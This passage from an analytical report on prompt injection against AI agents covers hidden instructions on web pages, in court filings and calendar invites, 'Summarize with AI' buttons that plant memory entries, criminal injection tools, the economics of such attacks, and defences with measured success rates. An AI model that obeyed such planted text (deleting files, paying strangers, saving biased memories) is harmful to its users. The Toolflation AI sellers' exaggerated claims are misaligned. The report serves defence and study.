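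A context bomb could also stop the owner's own agent. Tracebit replies that an agent with a specific job is less likely to open a decoy than an intruder who opens everything, and that owners can choose texts that affect only models they don't use. But Tracebit screened the July texts on agents doing routine maintenance, so a legitimate agent that opens the decoy may well stop.

Tracebit credits the idea to malicious software packages that contained text meant to make AI security tools refuse to examine them. The same kind of text can therefore protect a company or malware, and nobody could tell which from the wording.

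### Four tests of legitimacy

Four questions help to sort these cases: whether people can see the text, whether it concerns the owner's own content, whether it harms the agent's user, and whether that user would object to it.

| Text | Visible to people | Concerns the owner's content | Harms the user | User would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they wanted to copy |
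| Hidden order to print nonsense | No | Partly | Yes, it spoils the answer | Yes |
| Command to delete files | Usually not | No | Yes, badly | Yes |
| Reddit's test post | At most in Google's results | Yes | No | Probably not |

A copyright notice and a command to delete files are easy to judge. An order to print nonsense is harder, because a site owner may have good reasons for not wanting a page summarised, but obeying the order would replace the whole reply, including anything the agent had learned from other sites. A request to leave the page out of the answer would protect the owner just as well, and the user would lose only that page.

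Reddit's post was hard to see, but it is unclear whom it wronged. Visibility matters most when a text makes a request, because a user who can read the request can work out why the agent behaved oddly. A marked post like Reddit's makes no request. Hidden text can also be accidental. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Schlegel, writing as a judge, wonders whether court software sometimes reads a different document from the one on the page, and mentions text recognition errors as one possible cause.

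Whether the user would object is the weakest of the four tests, because people doing something wrong also object to being stopped. This test is also part of the definition of adversarial content, so a text can be both adversarial and legitimate. For example, a context bomb is hidden, ruins the user's work and would certainly annoy the user, but that user is breaking into someone's account. The harm test has to be limited to users who have a right to be on the site.

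The law gives even intruders some protection. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser wounded by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse. The owners had no right to shoot him in person to protect old jars and bottles, so they had no right to do it with a trap. A deletion command on a public page has the same fault on a smaller scale, and it targets a shopper's assistant as readily as a mass copier. The tests of harm and of the owner's own content therefore seem to deserve the most weight. An owner can reasonably refuse a machine, slow it down or mark what it takes, but should not tamper with the reader's computer.

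Babble sent only to a crawler that collects training data spoils nobody's answer that day, because no person is waiting for one. If a site sends the same babble to everything that isn't a browser, it will spoil some people's answers. Cloaking, which means showing different content to different visitors, is usually a sign of deceit, but here it would make the trap fairer by limiting it to training crawlers.

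### Publishers and users

The publishers' best argument is that notices don't work. Reddit says that in May 2024 it told Perplexity to stop scraping, that Perplexity promised to respect robots.txt, and that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold. According to the complaint, data Reddit subpoenaed from Google show that the three scraping companies opened about 3.1 billion results pages with Reddit content in 13 days of July 2025.

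Reddit sells licences to the same material, and argues that licensees will stop keeping to their terms if others can take it for free. Its users also have an interest, because someone who deletes a post about an addiction can't delete a scraper's copy. The judge in the case focused particularly on this problem when deciding whether Reddit had suffered an injury.

Perplexity replied to the lawsuit in a post on Reddit. According to Banner Witcoff's *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts*, the company argued that it does what human users do when they share content and links, and suggested that the lawsuit was really about Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI. The comparison with human users is a poor fit for billions of automated searches, but a much better one for an agent that opens a single public page because its user asked it to.

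That user may have no easy alternative. Someone who can't use a mouse, or can't read the page's language, may depend on an agent to use a page that is open to everyone else. If the site blocks the agent, the user at least knows it failed and can ask someone for help. The user may get a wrong answer without knowing why if the site gives the agent nonsense instead, while the AI company loses almost nothing.

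Many popular sites already refuse agents that identify themselves, so an owner rarely needs a trap to keep them out. Site owners have a stronger case for using traps against disguised agents, because they can't refuse an agent that looks like an ordinary copy of Chrome. But these traps will sometimes catch ordinary people's assistants too, which is a reason to keep their effects mild.

### Notices and barriers in court

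American courts have so far given notices less legal force than technical barriers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. In December 2025, a New York federal judge ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that crawling a site in violation of its robots.txt file does not break this rule (Sookman, 2025).

Reddit's case against Perplexity relied instead on a barrier, Google's SearchGuard, a system of scripts and puzzles meant to keep automated visitors off its results pages. Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Reddit had identified no protective measure covered by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and that merely buying scraped data is not an offence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Judge Paul Engelmayer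 let most of the DMCA claims proceed, in a reading of the law that Whitford calls broad in *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading* (2026).

The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), explains the judge's reasoning. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that a measure can't control access if people can read the same content freely. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors. At this stage a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that either company broke the law. In a separate case, a California court dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi because Google had not set out the terms of its licences.

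Both New York rulings concern how a visitor may access a page. According to the two summaries, neither ruling decides what an owner may plant on it, and Reddit's post is relevant only as evidence.

A notice has more legal force in the European Union. The 2019 Copyright Directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use in an appropriate way, such as in a machine-readable format. Copying a work despite a properly made notice can therefore be infringement.

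### White text in a court filing

The first American ruling on a planted instruction concerned a court filing rather than a website. Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, asked a Connecticut court for a default judgment, and the court refused. He filed again, with instructions in tiny white type that were meant to make any AI model reviewing the document agree with it and help reverse the refusal.

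*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed the unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. He warned Elliott, who hid more text in later filings. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* mentions a link related to SpongeBob SquarePants. The judge ordered Elliott to show why he should not be punished, as *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) also describes. Elliott said he had been auditing the court, which he believed was using AI to make decisions. According to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), the court doesn't use AI, so the instructions could not have affected the outcome.

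The judge punished the attempt anyway on 6 August 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that he objected to hidden communication of any kind, and compared it to a private word with the court that the other side can't hear or answer. Bush and Gray add that he found the conduct incompatible with the good faith that Connecticut's court rules require filers to certify. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now submit paper copies, so he can still use the courts but the trick won't work.

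A Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers for a similar trick. They used white-on-white text to tell the court's AI tools to review a petition without challenging it, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). Alston & Bird report that one of the court's AI tools detected the text.

Both courts were enforcing the rules of their own proceedings, where parties owe the judge candour and must let the other side see every argument. Website owners owe strangers no such duty, so these rulings don't make hidden text on a web page unlawful. They do support using the visibility test wherever someone else has a right to see and answer the text a machine reads.

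### When an agent obeys

Computer misuse laws fit the command to delete files best. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment of the integrity or availability of data. The defence could argue that text on a page has not been transmitted to anyone in particular, or that the user authorised the deletion by giving the agent permission to delete files. Both arguments seem weak if the author clearly meant the command to run.

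The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits planted instructions even better. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer, or done recklessly as to whether they will. Causing an act counts as doing it, and the impairment can be temporary. A prosecutor might try to apply this to an instruction that tells an agent to print nonsense, though it is doubtful that a useless answer counts as impairment. A maze seems even safer for its owner, since it only responds to requests that the crawler itself makes.

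Neither statute has an exception for owners defending their own sites. This matters for one defence that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues demonstrated, which induces an attacking agent to run untrusted code and could give the defender access to the attacker's systems. The attacker may well be working from a third person's hijacked computer, in which case the defender would be breaking into that person's computer.

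Consumer protection law covers businesses that plant text to win sales. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The fake page that demanded a $3 licence fee would be deceptive because it showed people the same lie it showed agents. The law is less clear on text that fools only agents, because the usual test is whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer, and the consumer never sees the text. The Commission could instead call the practice unfair, which requires a substantial injury that no benefit outweighs and that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and they can hardly avoid harm from text that only the agent reads.

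Under the American E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Courts would have to decide whether an unwanted purchase caused by a planted instruction is attributable to the user. Fraud normally lets a victim cancel a contract, but this is of little use if the seller has vanished. Attribution also matters for site owners' notices, because American courts generally enforce a website's terms only against visitors who had reasonable notice of them and showed agreement. It is unclear whether an agent's reading of the terms counts as notice to its user.

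If an agent obeys a planted order, the obvious person to blame is whoever planted it, but that person is often hard to find, so the victim may turn to the agent's developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer whose product is defective remains liable even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. The directive covers the destruction of private data, so a consumer whose agent deleted the family photographs might have a claim. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a stolen payment would probably fall outside it, as would damage to data the victim used for work.

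No published judgment appears to have settled whether planting an instruction on one's own website can be computer misuse, whether a maze or a context bomb is lawful, or whether users must honour purchases that their agents made on a stranger's orders. No judgment appears to have divided a loss between the author of a planted instruction, the agent's developer and a user who had switched off confirmations either. A $3 payment to an anonymous scammer is unlikely to lead to a judgment, because a lawsuit would cost far more than the victim lost.

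## Costs, gains and who pays

Text aimed at AI agents costs very little to plant, but most agents that read it won't do what its author wants. A simple formula shows when planting it is worthwhile:

expected profit = visits by agents × share that obey × share with the needed authority × gain per success − cost

In an example with invented figures, a thief spends $20 setting up a web page with a hidden instruction to pay $50. Agents visit the page 5,000 times and obey in 0.6% of visits, or 30. If 1% of those agents can pay without their user's approval, the thief can expect 0.3 payments, worth $15, for an expected loss of $5. If 10% can, the thief can expect three payments and a profit of $130.

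The page breaks even when about 1.3% of the agents that follow its instructions can make payments. A fairly small change in what users allow their agents to do can therefore make an unprofitable attack profitable.

Doubling any of the first four factors doubles the revenue, but in practice authority probably matters most to a thief, because a thief can rarely give an agent a payment tool that it lacks. The thief has more control over the other factors, since search spam can bring more visits and better wording can make more agents obey. Cost matters least in this example, since the thief would have made only $15 in the first case even if the page had been free.

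The factors may also depend on each other. A small model that summarises pages may often obey planted instructions but have no way to pay, while a shopping agent with a payment tool may run on a stronger model that rarely obeys them. The share of agents with authority must therefore be calculated only among those that obey. In this example, using the average across all agents would make the attack look more profitable than it is.

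A marketer doesn't need the agent to have any authority, because the user makes the purchase. The share of users who follow the agent's recommendation replaces authority as a factor. Each sale may bring in only a few dollars, so the marketer mainly needs to get into many answers. A company also has more to lose than a thief, because search engines may demote its whole site.

A propagandist succeeds as soon as an agent repeats a false claim, so it doesn't matter what else the agent is authorized to do. The propagandist gains influence instead of money, and a government can keep funding a campaign that never earns anything. The number of agent visits probably matters most, particularly visits from agents answering questions that few other sources cover.

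### Evidence on each factor

Figures for automated traffic are a poor guide to how many agents a planted page could reach. The chief executive of Cloudflare said in June that automated systems make 57.5% of requests for web content, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Tech Times credits agentic AI in its headline, but the figure covers every kind of bot, including those that don't use a language model, so agents' share must be smaller and could be much smaller.

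Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months. An agent that logs in can act through its user's account, so this may mean that agents are gaining authority. But the growth rate doesn't show how many such agents there are, and DataDome sells protection against bots.

A planted page can reach an AI system without ranking near the top of search results. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search assistant, about popular topics. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page that ranked below tenth in Bing's ordinary index.

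The share of agents that obey depends heavily on how the planted instructions are worded. The invented 0.6% matches the rate for closed-source models in the summary test by Khodayari and colleagues, but the MemGhost emails suggest that a skilled attacker could achieve a far higher rate.

Skilled wording helps sellers too. In an example from *SCI-Defense* (2026), a seller could move an engine hose from tenth to first in a model's ranking by adding a passage to the listing. The passage read like a satisfied buyer's account and criticised rival products by name.

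Nestaas and colleagues also planted text on one page to make Bing cite only an invented newspaper, the Nachmittag Post, whose articles were on other pages. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% when a page promoted its own product. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the planted text, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that page. A 25% success rate could still satisfy a propagandist who doesn't need to make a profit.

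There is less evidence on what agents are authorised to do. Zscaler gave every model a payment tool in its test of the fake $3 licence, so the result doesn't show how many agents in ordinary use can pay without approval.

The gain per successful attack ranges from $3 for that licence to at least $150,000 for the wallet linked to Grok, though most of that money was later returned. It would take 50,000 licence fees to match one $150,000 theft, so skilled attackers may be more interested in a few agents with a lot of authority than in many with little.

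Companies have a different reason to influence AI answers. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in the United States. It says that advertising doesn't affect the answers, so a company can't buy a place in them. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, argue that companies therefore have a strong incentive to influence the answers by other means, because a mention in an answer can be worth more than an advertisement below it.

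The costs are low for everyone. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) cites researchers who spent about $15 to $450 on AI models, depending on the provider, in experiments on manipulating rankings. Someone who copies an existing instruction spends almost nothing.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to get favourable entries into AI assistants' memories. They used the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites have. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant, and the link's address can contain a prompt. Visitors expect the prompt to ask for a summary, but in the cases Microsoft found, it also told the assistant to remember the company, for example as a trusted source on its subject.

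When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant receives the company's prompt as if the visitor had written it, so training models to put the user's words first doesn't help. If the assistant saves the entry, it may favour the company in later conversations.

Microsoft's security researchers looked for such prompts in links in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses rather than scammers. The most aggressive prompts contained complete advertising copy, with product features and selling points. One prompt involved a security company, and another promoted a site whose address was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site.

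The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools. CiteMET, a freely available code package, adds these buttons to a website, and plugins do the same, so a company needs hardly any technical skill. The makers market such tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Google also searched Common Crawl and found an elaborate promotional instruction that an SEO program had apparently generated.

Under the profit formula, the buttons might be worthwhile even at a very low success rate, because they cost almost nothing and one saved entry could influence many later answers.

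But Microsoft counted attempts and didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a biased assistant's advice is hypothetical. The researchers note that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurs. Many more companies may be doing this, though, because a count based on email misses every button whose link nobody emailed.

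A saved entry can also benefit people other than the company. If an assistant treats a whole site as authoritative, it may also trust the comments and forum posts there, which anyone could have written.

### Tools for sale to criminals

In *Notes from Underground*, the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents (covered in August by Underhill, 2026, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). The company found advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

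The calendar tool works because an invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it. The attacker puts the instruction in the meeting's agenda, and if the victim's assistant summarises the agenda, it reads the instruction without the victim having opened anything. In older calendar-invitation scams, the victim still had to click a link.

Other tools look less reliable. Proofpoint points out that one puts its instruction in a part of a PDF file that an agent may never read. Many antivirus programs checked the same file and did not flag it, because it contained no harmful code.

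An attacker who earns $50 per success recovers the cost of a $150 monthly subscription after three successes. At the invented rates from the earlier example, three successes would take 50,000 visits if 1% of the agents that follow the planted instructions can make payments, or 5,000 if 10% can. But a criminal who uses email can choose the victims and might need far fewer attempts to steal something more valuable.

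The existence of these tools doesn't prove that the attacks make money, because the seller earns the subscription fee whether or not the tool works. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and reports no victims. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a rise since January 2026 in criminal forum posts offering to hire or work with AI specialists, but the posters may want them for other work, such as writing scam messages.

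### The sellers' dilemma

A marketer's gain also depends on what rivals do. Nestaas and colleagues studied this with 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories. They asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search these pages and recommend a product. Some pages contained planted instructions to recommend only that page's product.

Bing always recommended both of the comparable cameras when neither camera's page contained planted instructions. When one page contained an instruction, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The promoted camera's rate was already 100%, so the attack worked entirely by reducing recommendations for its rival.

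The invented cameras also competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without planted instructions and 59.4% with them, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

In the main experiment, the researchers varied how many of four competing products had a planted instruction on their pages. A seller got more recommendations by adding an instruction, whatever the other sellers did. But as more sellers added them, all of the products ended up with fewer recommendations than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

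This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. Each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had.

Hu describes the dilemma with a model of two sellers who split a market equally if neither manipulates. An attack costs *c*, as a share of the market, and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction *β* of its value, because the AI's answers have become worse and users trust them less. The expected profits are:

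- ½ for each seller if neither manipulates
- ½ + *p*/2 − *c* for a seller who manipulates alone
- (1 − *p*)/2 for that seller's rival
- ½ − (1 − *β*)*p*²/2 − *c* for each seller if both manipulate

The table applies these formulas to invented values. The market is worth $100, an attack costs $5 and succeeds 60% of the time, and the market loses half its value if both attacks succeed. Each cell gives seller A's expected profit, followed by seller B's.

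| | B refrains | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | $50, $50 | $20, $75 |
| A manipulates | $75, $20 | $36, $36 |

A earns more by manipulating whether or not B does. If B refrains, A can earn $75 instead of $50, and if B manipulates, A can earn $36 instead of $20. B has the same incentives, so both manipulate and each earns $36 instead of the $50 each could have earned if both had refrained. Together they lose $28, of which $10 pays for the attacks and $18 comes from the damage to the market.

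Sellers who compete for a long time may be able to avoid this, because each can threaten to retaliate. If one act of manipulation would make both sellers manipulate forever, the values in the table give them reason to refrain as long as each values a dollar of next-period profit at 64 cents or more today. Hu assumes that each seller can see what the other has done. In reality, sellers mostly see only the AI's answers, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

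In the model, a partial defence can also make restraint harder. If attacks always succeeded, sellers would refrain as long as they valued a future dollar at 60 cents or more. Reducing the success rate to 60% raises that threshold to 64 cents, because a conflict in which many attacks fail does less damage and so deters less. A stronger defence helps: at a success rate of 20% the threshold falls to 45 cents, and at 10% even a single attack is no longer profitable.

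Nestaas and colleagues found a similar pattern with plugins, an early way of connecting tools to chatbots. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral news plugin that drew on many sources. A plugin for a single news outlet could override this preference with extreme claims about itself and its rivals. When several plugins made such claims, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none.

These experiments used models from 2024, and the researchers told the search assistants to look on a particular site, which few real users would do. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the experiments show how pages interfere with each other once an AI system has retrieved them, but not what would happen on the open web if manipulation became common.

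### When every seller joins in

Methods milder than planted instructions often achieve little, even for the first seller to use them. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods such as adding statistics or making the text sound more authoritative on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Most methods had hardly any effect on how early an AI answer cited the page, and the gains shrank as more competing pages used them. The order in which the model received the pages mattered much more. A company that pays for this kind of rewriting may get nothing for its money.

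False evidence can be much more effective. Chu and Hou gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. Although the products had identical ratings, prices and ingredients, the models always recommended the well-known brand. The researchers then added authoritative claims, such as made-up clinical trial results, to some of the invented brands' descriptions. The last column of the table shows the recommendations that the well-known brand lost per brand with such claims.

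| Invented brands with a false claim | Well-known brand's share | Share of each brand with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

In a separate comparison, such a claim helped a product as much as a 15.3% price cut and cost nothing to write. But once all nine brands made one, the claims no longer distinguished them, and the models mostly went back to choosing the familiar brand.

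Chu and Hou describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because invented brands without a claim got no recommendations when a rival had one. But those brands also got none when nobody made a claim. When all nine made claims, each did very slightly better than when none did, so they are worse off only if the effort costs more than it earns. Only the well-known brand lost recommendations, and it lost the most when just one rival made a claim.

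Exaggeration can also spread without anyone asking for it. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets with AI buyers and sellers. In each market, ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram competed to answer questions. Between rounds, an AI seller could rewrite each tool's description, with the sole objective of getting the tool chosen more often. The researchers had already run every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions.

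All five models that acted as sellers came to overstate in their descriptions what their tools delivered. With four of the models, buyers still mostly chose tools that worked. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions were nearly the same. Buyers then took the first tool on the list in 61% to 79% of cases, and their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return kept the exaggeration mild.

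### Do crude attacks mean there is little to gain?

Most planted instructions that researchers have found on web pages are crude. If there were much money in them, criminals would presumably have put more work into them by now.

This argument has some support. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out harmful actions even after an attacker had taken control of them. Investing in such attacks would have made little sense. The thief in the first example also has little reason to invest as long as only 1% of obedient agents can pay.

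But this could change quickly. In the same example, the thief has no reason to act while 1% of those agents can pay, but would have good reason to copy the page onto many sites once 10% can. We therefore can't use a lack of serious attacks below the break-even point to predict what will happen above it.

Criminals may also ignore planted instructions, even if they are already profitable, because ordinary scams earn more. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to switch to targeting AI agents while deceiving people still works so well. If that is right, they would turn to agents if people became harder to fool, even if agents became no easier to fool.

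Attackers seem to put more effort into attacking agents that have more authority. Many of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub targeted a particular project's coding agent, as one would expect if attackers work harder when they could gain more.

Marketers don't need sophisticated methods. The prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons are mostly one or two plain sentences, and a company can add them with a plugin. Their simplicity isn't evidence that they are unprofitable.

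The crude instructions on ordinary web pages are therefore fairly good evidence that stealing from the agents that read those pages has not paid well so far. They are weak evidence about coding agents, marketing or a future in which many more agents can spend money.

### Who bears the cost

Users lose money or get worse advice, often without finding out. A biased memory entry is especially hard to notice because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. In the markets Tang and colleagues set up, the buyers with Gemini sellers lost most of their answers on Amazon because of a competition they had no part in.

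Honest sellers can lose business without changing anything on their own pages, as happened with the second camera in Nestaas and colleagues' experiment. This can happen even when users aren't harmed. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the seller model, the best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 21%, but buyers still got their answers because the other tools they chose worked.

Small, honest newcomers may be in the worst position. In Chu and Hou's experiment, an unknown brand with an honest description got no recommendations when a rival made a false claim. When everyone made false claims, the models went back to recommending the well-known brand. An honest newcomer would need a real advantage visible to the model. In another of their tests, a rating less than a tenth of a star higher was enough to take half of the recommendations from the well-known brand.

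The companies that make agents pay for filters, testing and repairs. Microsoft, for example, has added protections to Copilot against planted prompts and continues to develop them. Caution can also make an assistant less useful, as when Claude 3 Opus refused to recommend any product.

Agent makers don't bear the full cost of the manipulation. A user whose agent sends money to a thief may complain, demand compensation or switch to another product, but one who buys a slightly worse camera on an assistant's advice will probably never know. Agent makers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to prevent theft than biased recommendations, even if those recommendations cost users more in total.

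## Defences and their limits

Agent makers can try to stop a model from following planted instructions, and they can limit the damage when it does follow them. Most serious proposals do both, because nobody has found a way to make a model immune.

### Why a complete fix may not exist

The argument that prompt injection can't be fully fixed starts from a point David C made in a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model reads instructions and data in one stream and has no built-in distinction between them, so training, marking and screening can only add one on top. An attacker whose instruction fails can keep rewording it until an attempt eventually succeeds.

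SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, because developers adopted safer defaults after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches involving language models, which have no equivalent of the parameterised query to stop such attacks.

The usual reply is that imperfect security is acceptable if attacks rarely succeed and the successful ones can do little harm, just as banks accept some card fraud. David C partly agrees, recommending ways to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The disagreement is therefore about how rarely attacks succeed and how much authority agents should have.

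Today's models read instructions and data as a single stream, so nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse a planted instruction. This doesn't mean that attacks will often succeed. The limit also applies to the model rather than the whole system, because ordinary software around the model can keep a stranger's text away from the part that decides what to do.

### Training and filters

Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages and tool results. This stops most simple planted instructions from working, with little inconvenience to the user, although a well-trained model may also ignore a helpful instruction, such as a request in a supplier's documentation to read the index first.

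Training works better when the model can tell where text came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users pasted into their messages. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains the difference. The software labels a page fetched by an agent as a tool result, but an email pasted into the chat becomes part of the user's message, which the model has learned to trust. Only the wording then distinguishes the email from the user's request.

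Filters check the text before the model acts on it. David C advises against lists of forbidden phrases, because there are too many ways to reword an attack. Newer filters use a trained classifier instead. Anthropic's version, which it calls a probe, looks for content in tool results that resembles a planted instruction. Anthropic tested a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 attempts per test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards barely lowered the success rate, so the presence of a filter is weak evidence of protection unless someone has measured what it stops.

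An agent can also drop text that a person wouldn't see. This would remove most of the instructions that researchers have found on web pages, and in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub test no model complied once the hidden comments were gone. The agent has to render each page to know what is visible, which takes time, and it may lose useful material such as image descriptions or the contents of a closed menu. Instructions in plain view, such as those in a product review, still get through.

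Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The attacker moves second*, broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

### How a 1% rate grows

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten attempts, that chance is 9.6%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

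Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula's prediction with what testers measured.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9.1% |

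The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from the technology news site VentureBeat. The Fable 5.1 row uses results that Anthropic published in September 2026. In those results, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, all of them in 10 of the 110 scenarios.

The formula overestimates how often attacks succeed because some tasks are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, only about 10% of the tasks have been compromised, because the repeated attempts succeed only on the vulnerable ones. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how a low success rate can add up over many attempts, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

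This correction helps a single user more than users as a group. If 10,000 agents each read a planted page once and the success rate is 1%, the attacker can expect about 100 successes whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the agents all run the same model on similar tasks, the attack may be more likely to succeed on nearly all of them or almost none.

How freely attackers can retry is also open to dispute. Anthropic lets the attacker in its tests practise on the scenarios it will face, but argues that real attackers seldom know how their target is set up and risk detection with each attempt. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. But each new visit to a planted page gives the attacker another try with almost no extra effort. Attackers can also practise in private, as MemGhost's developers did with a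 local imitation of an agent. An attacker usually gets little feedback from a live page, however, because an agent that notices the instruction and ignores it looks much like one that never noticed it.

### Success rates in late 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, contains some of the most detailed recent figures on attacks against AI agents. It includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Gray Swan ran public competitions to find such attacks, then chose 1,804 of those that worked on several models. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and the attacks are designed to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or making payments.

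| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest rate, according to Digital Matters.

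Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran it. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had some. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks would be best suited to those models. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody had designed these attacks for the models in the table.

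The age of the attacks also affects the results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier edition of the benchmark. The rate was 4.8% after Gray Swan added nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The newer test also included automatic switches to other models, but much of the rise probably comes from the new material.

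Attackers that learn from their failures succeed far more often. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models before it attacks the new models. The table below shows Fable 5.1's results in four tests, first without extra safeguards and then with them. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

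| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
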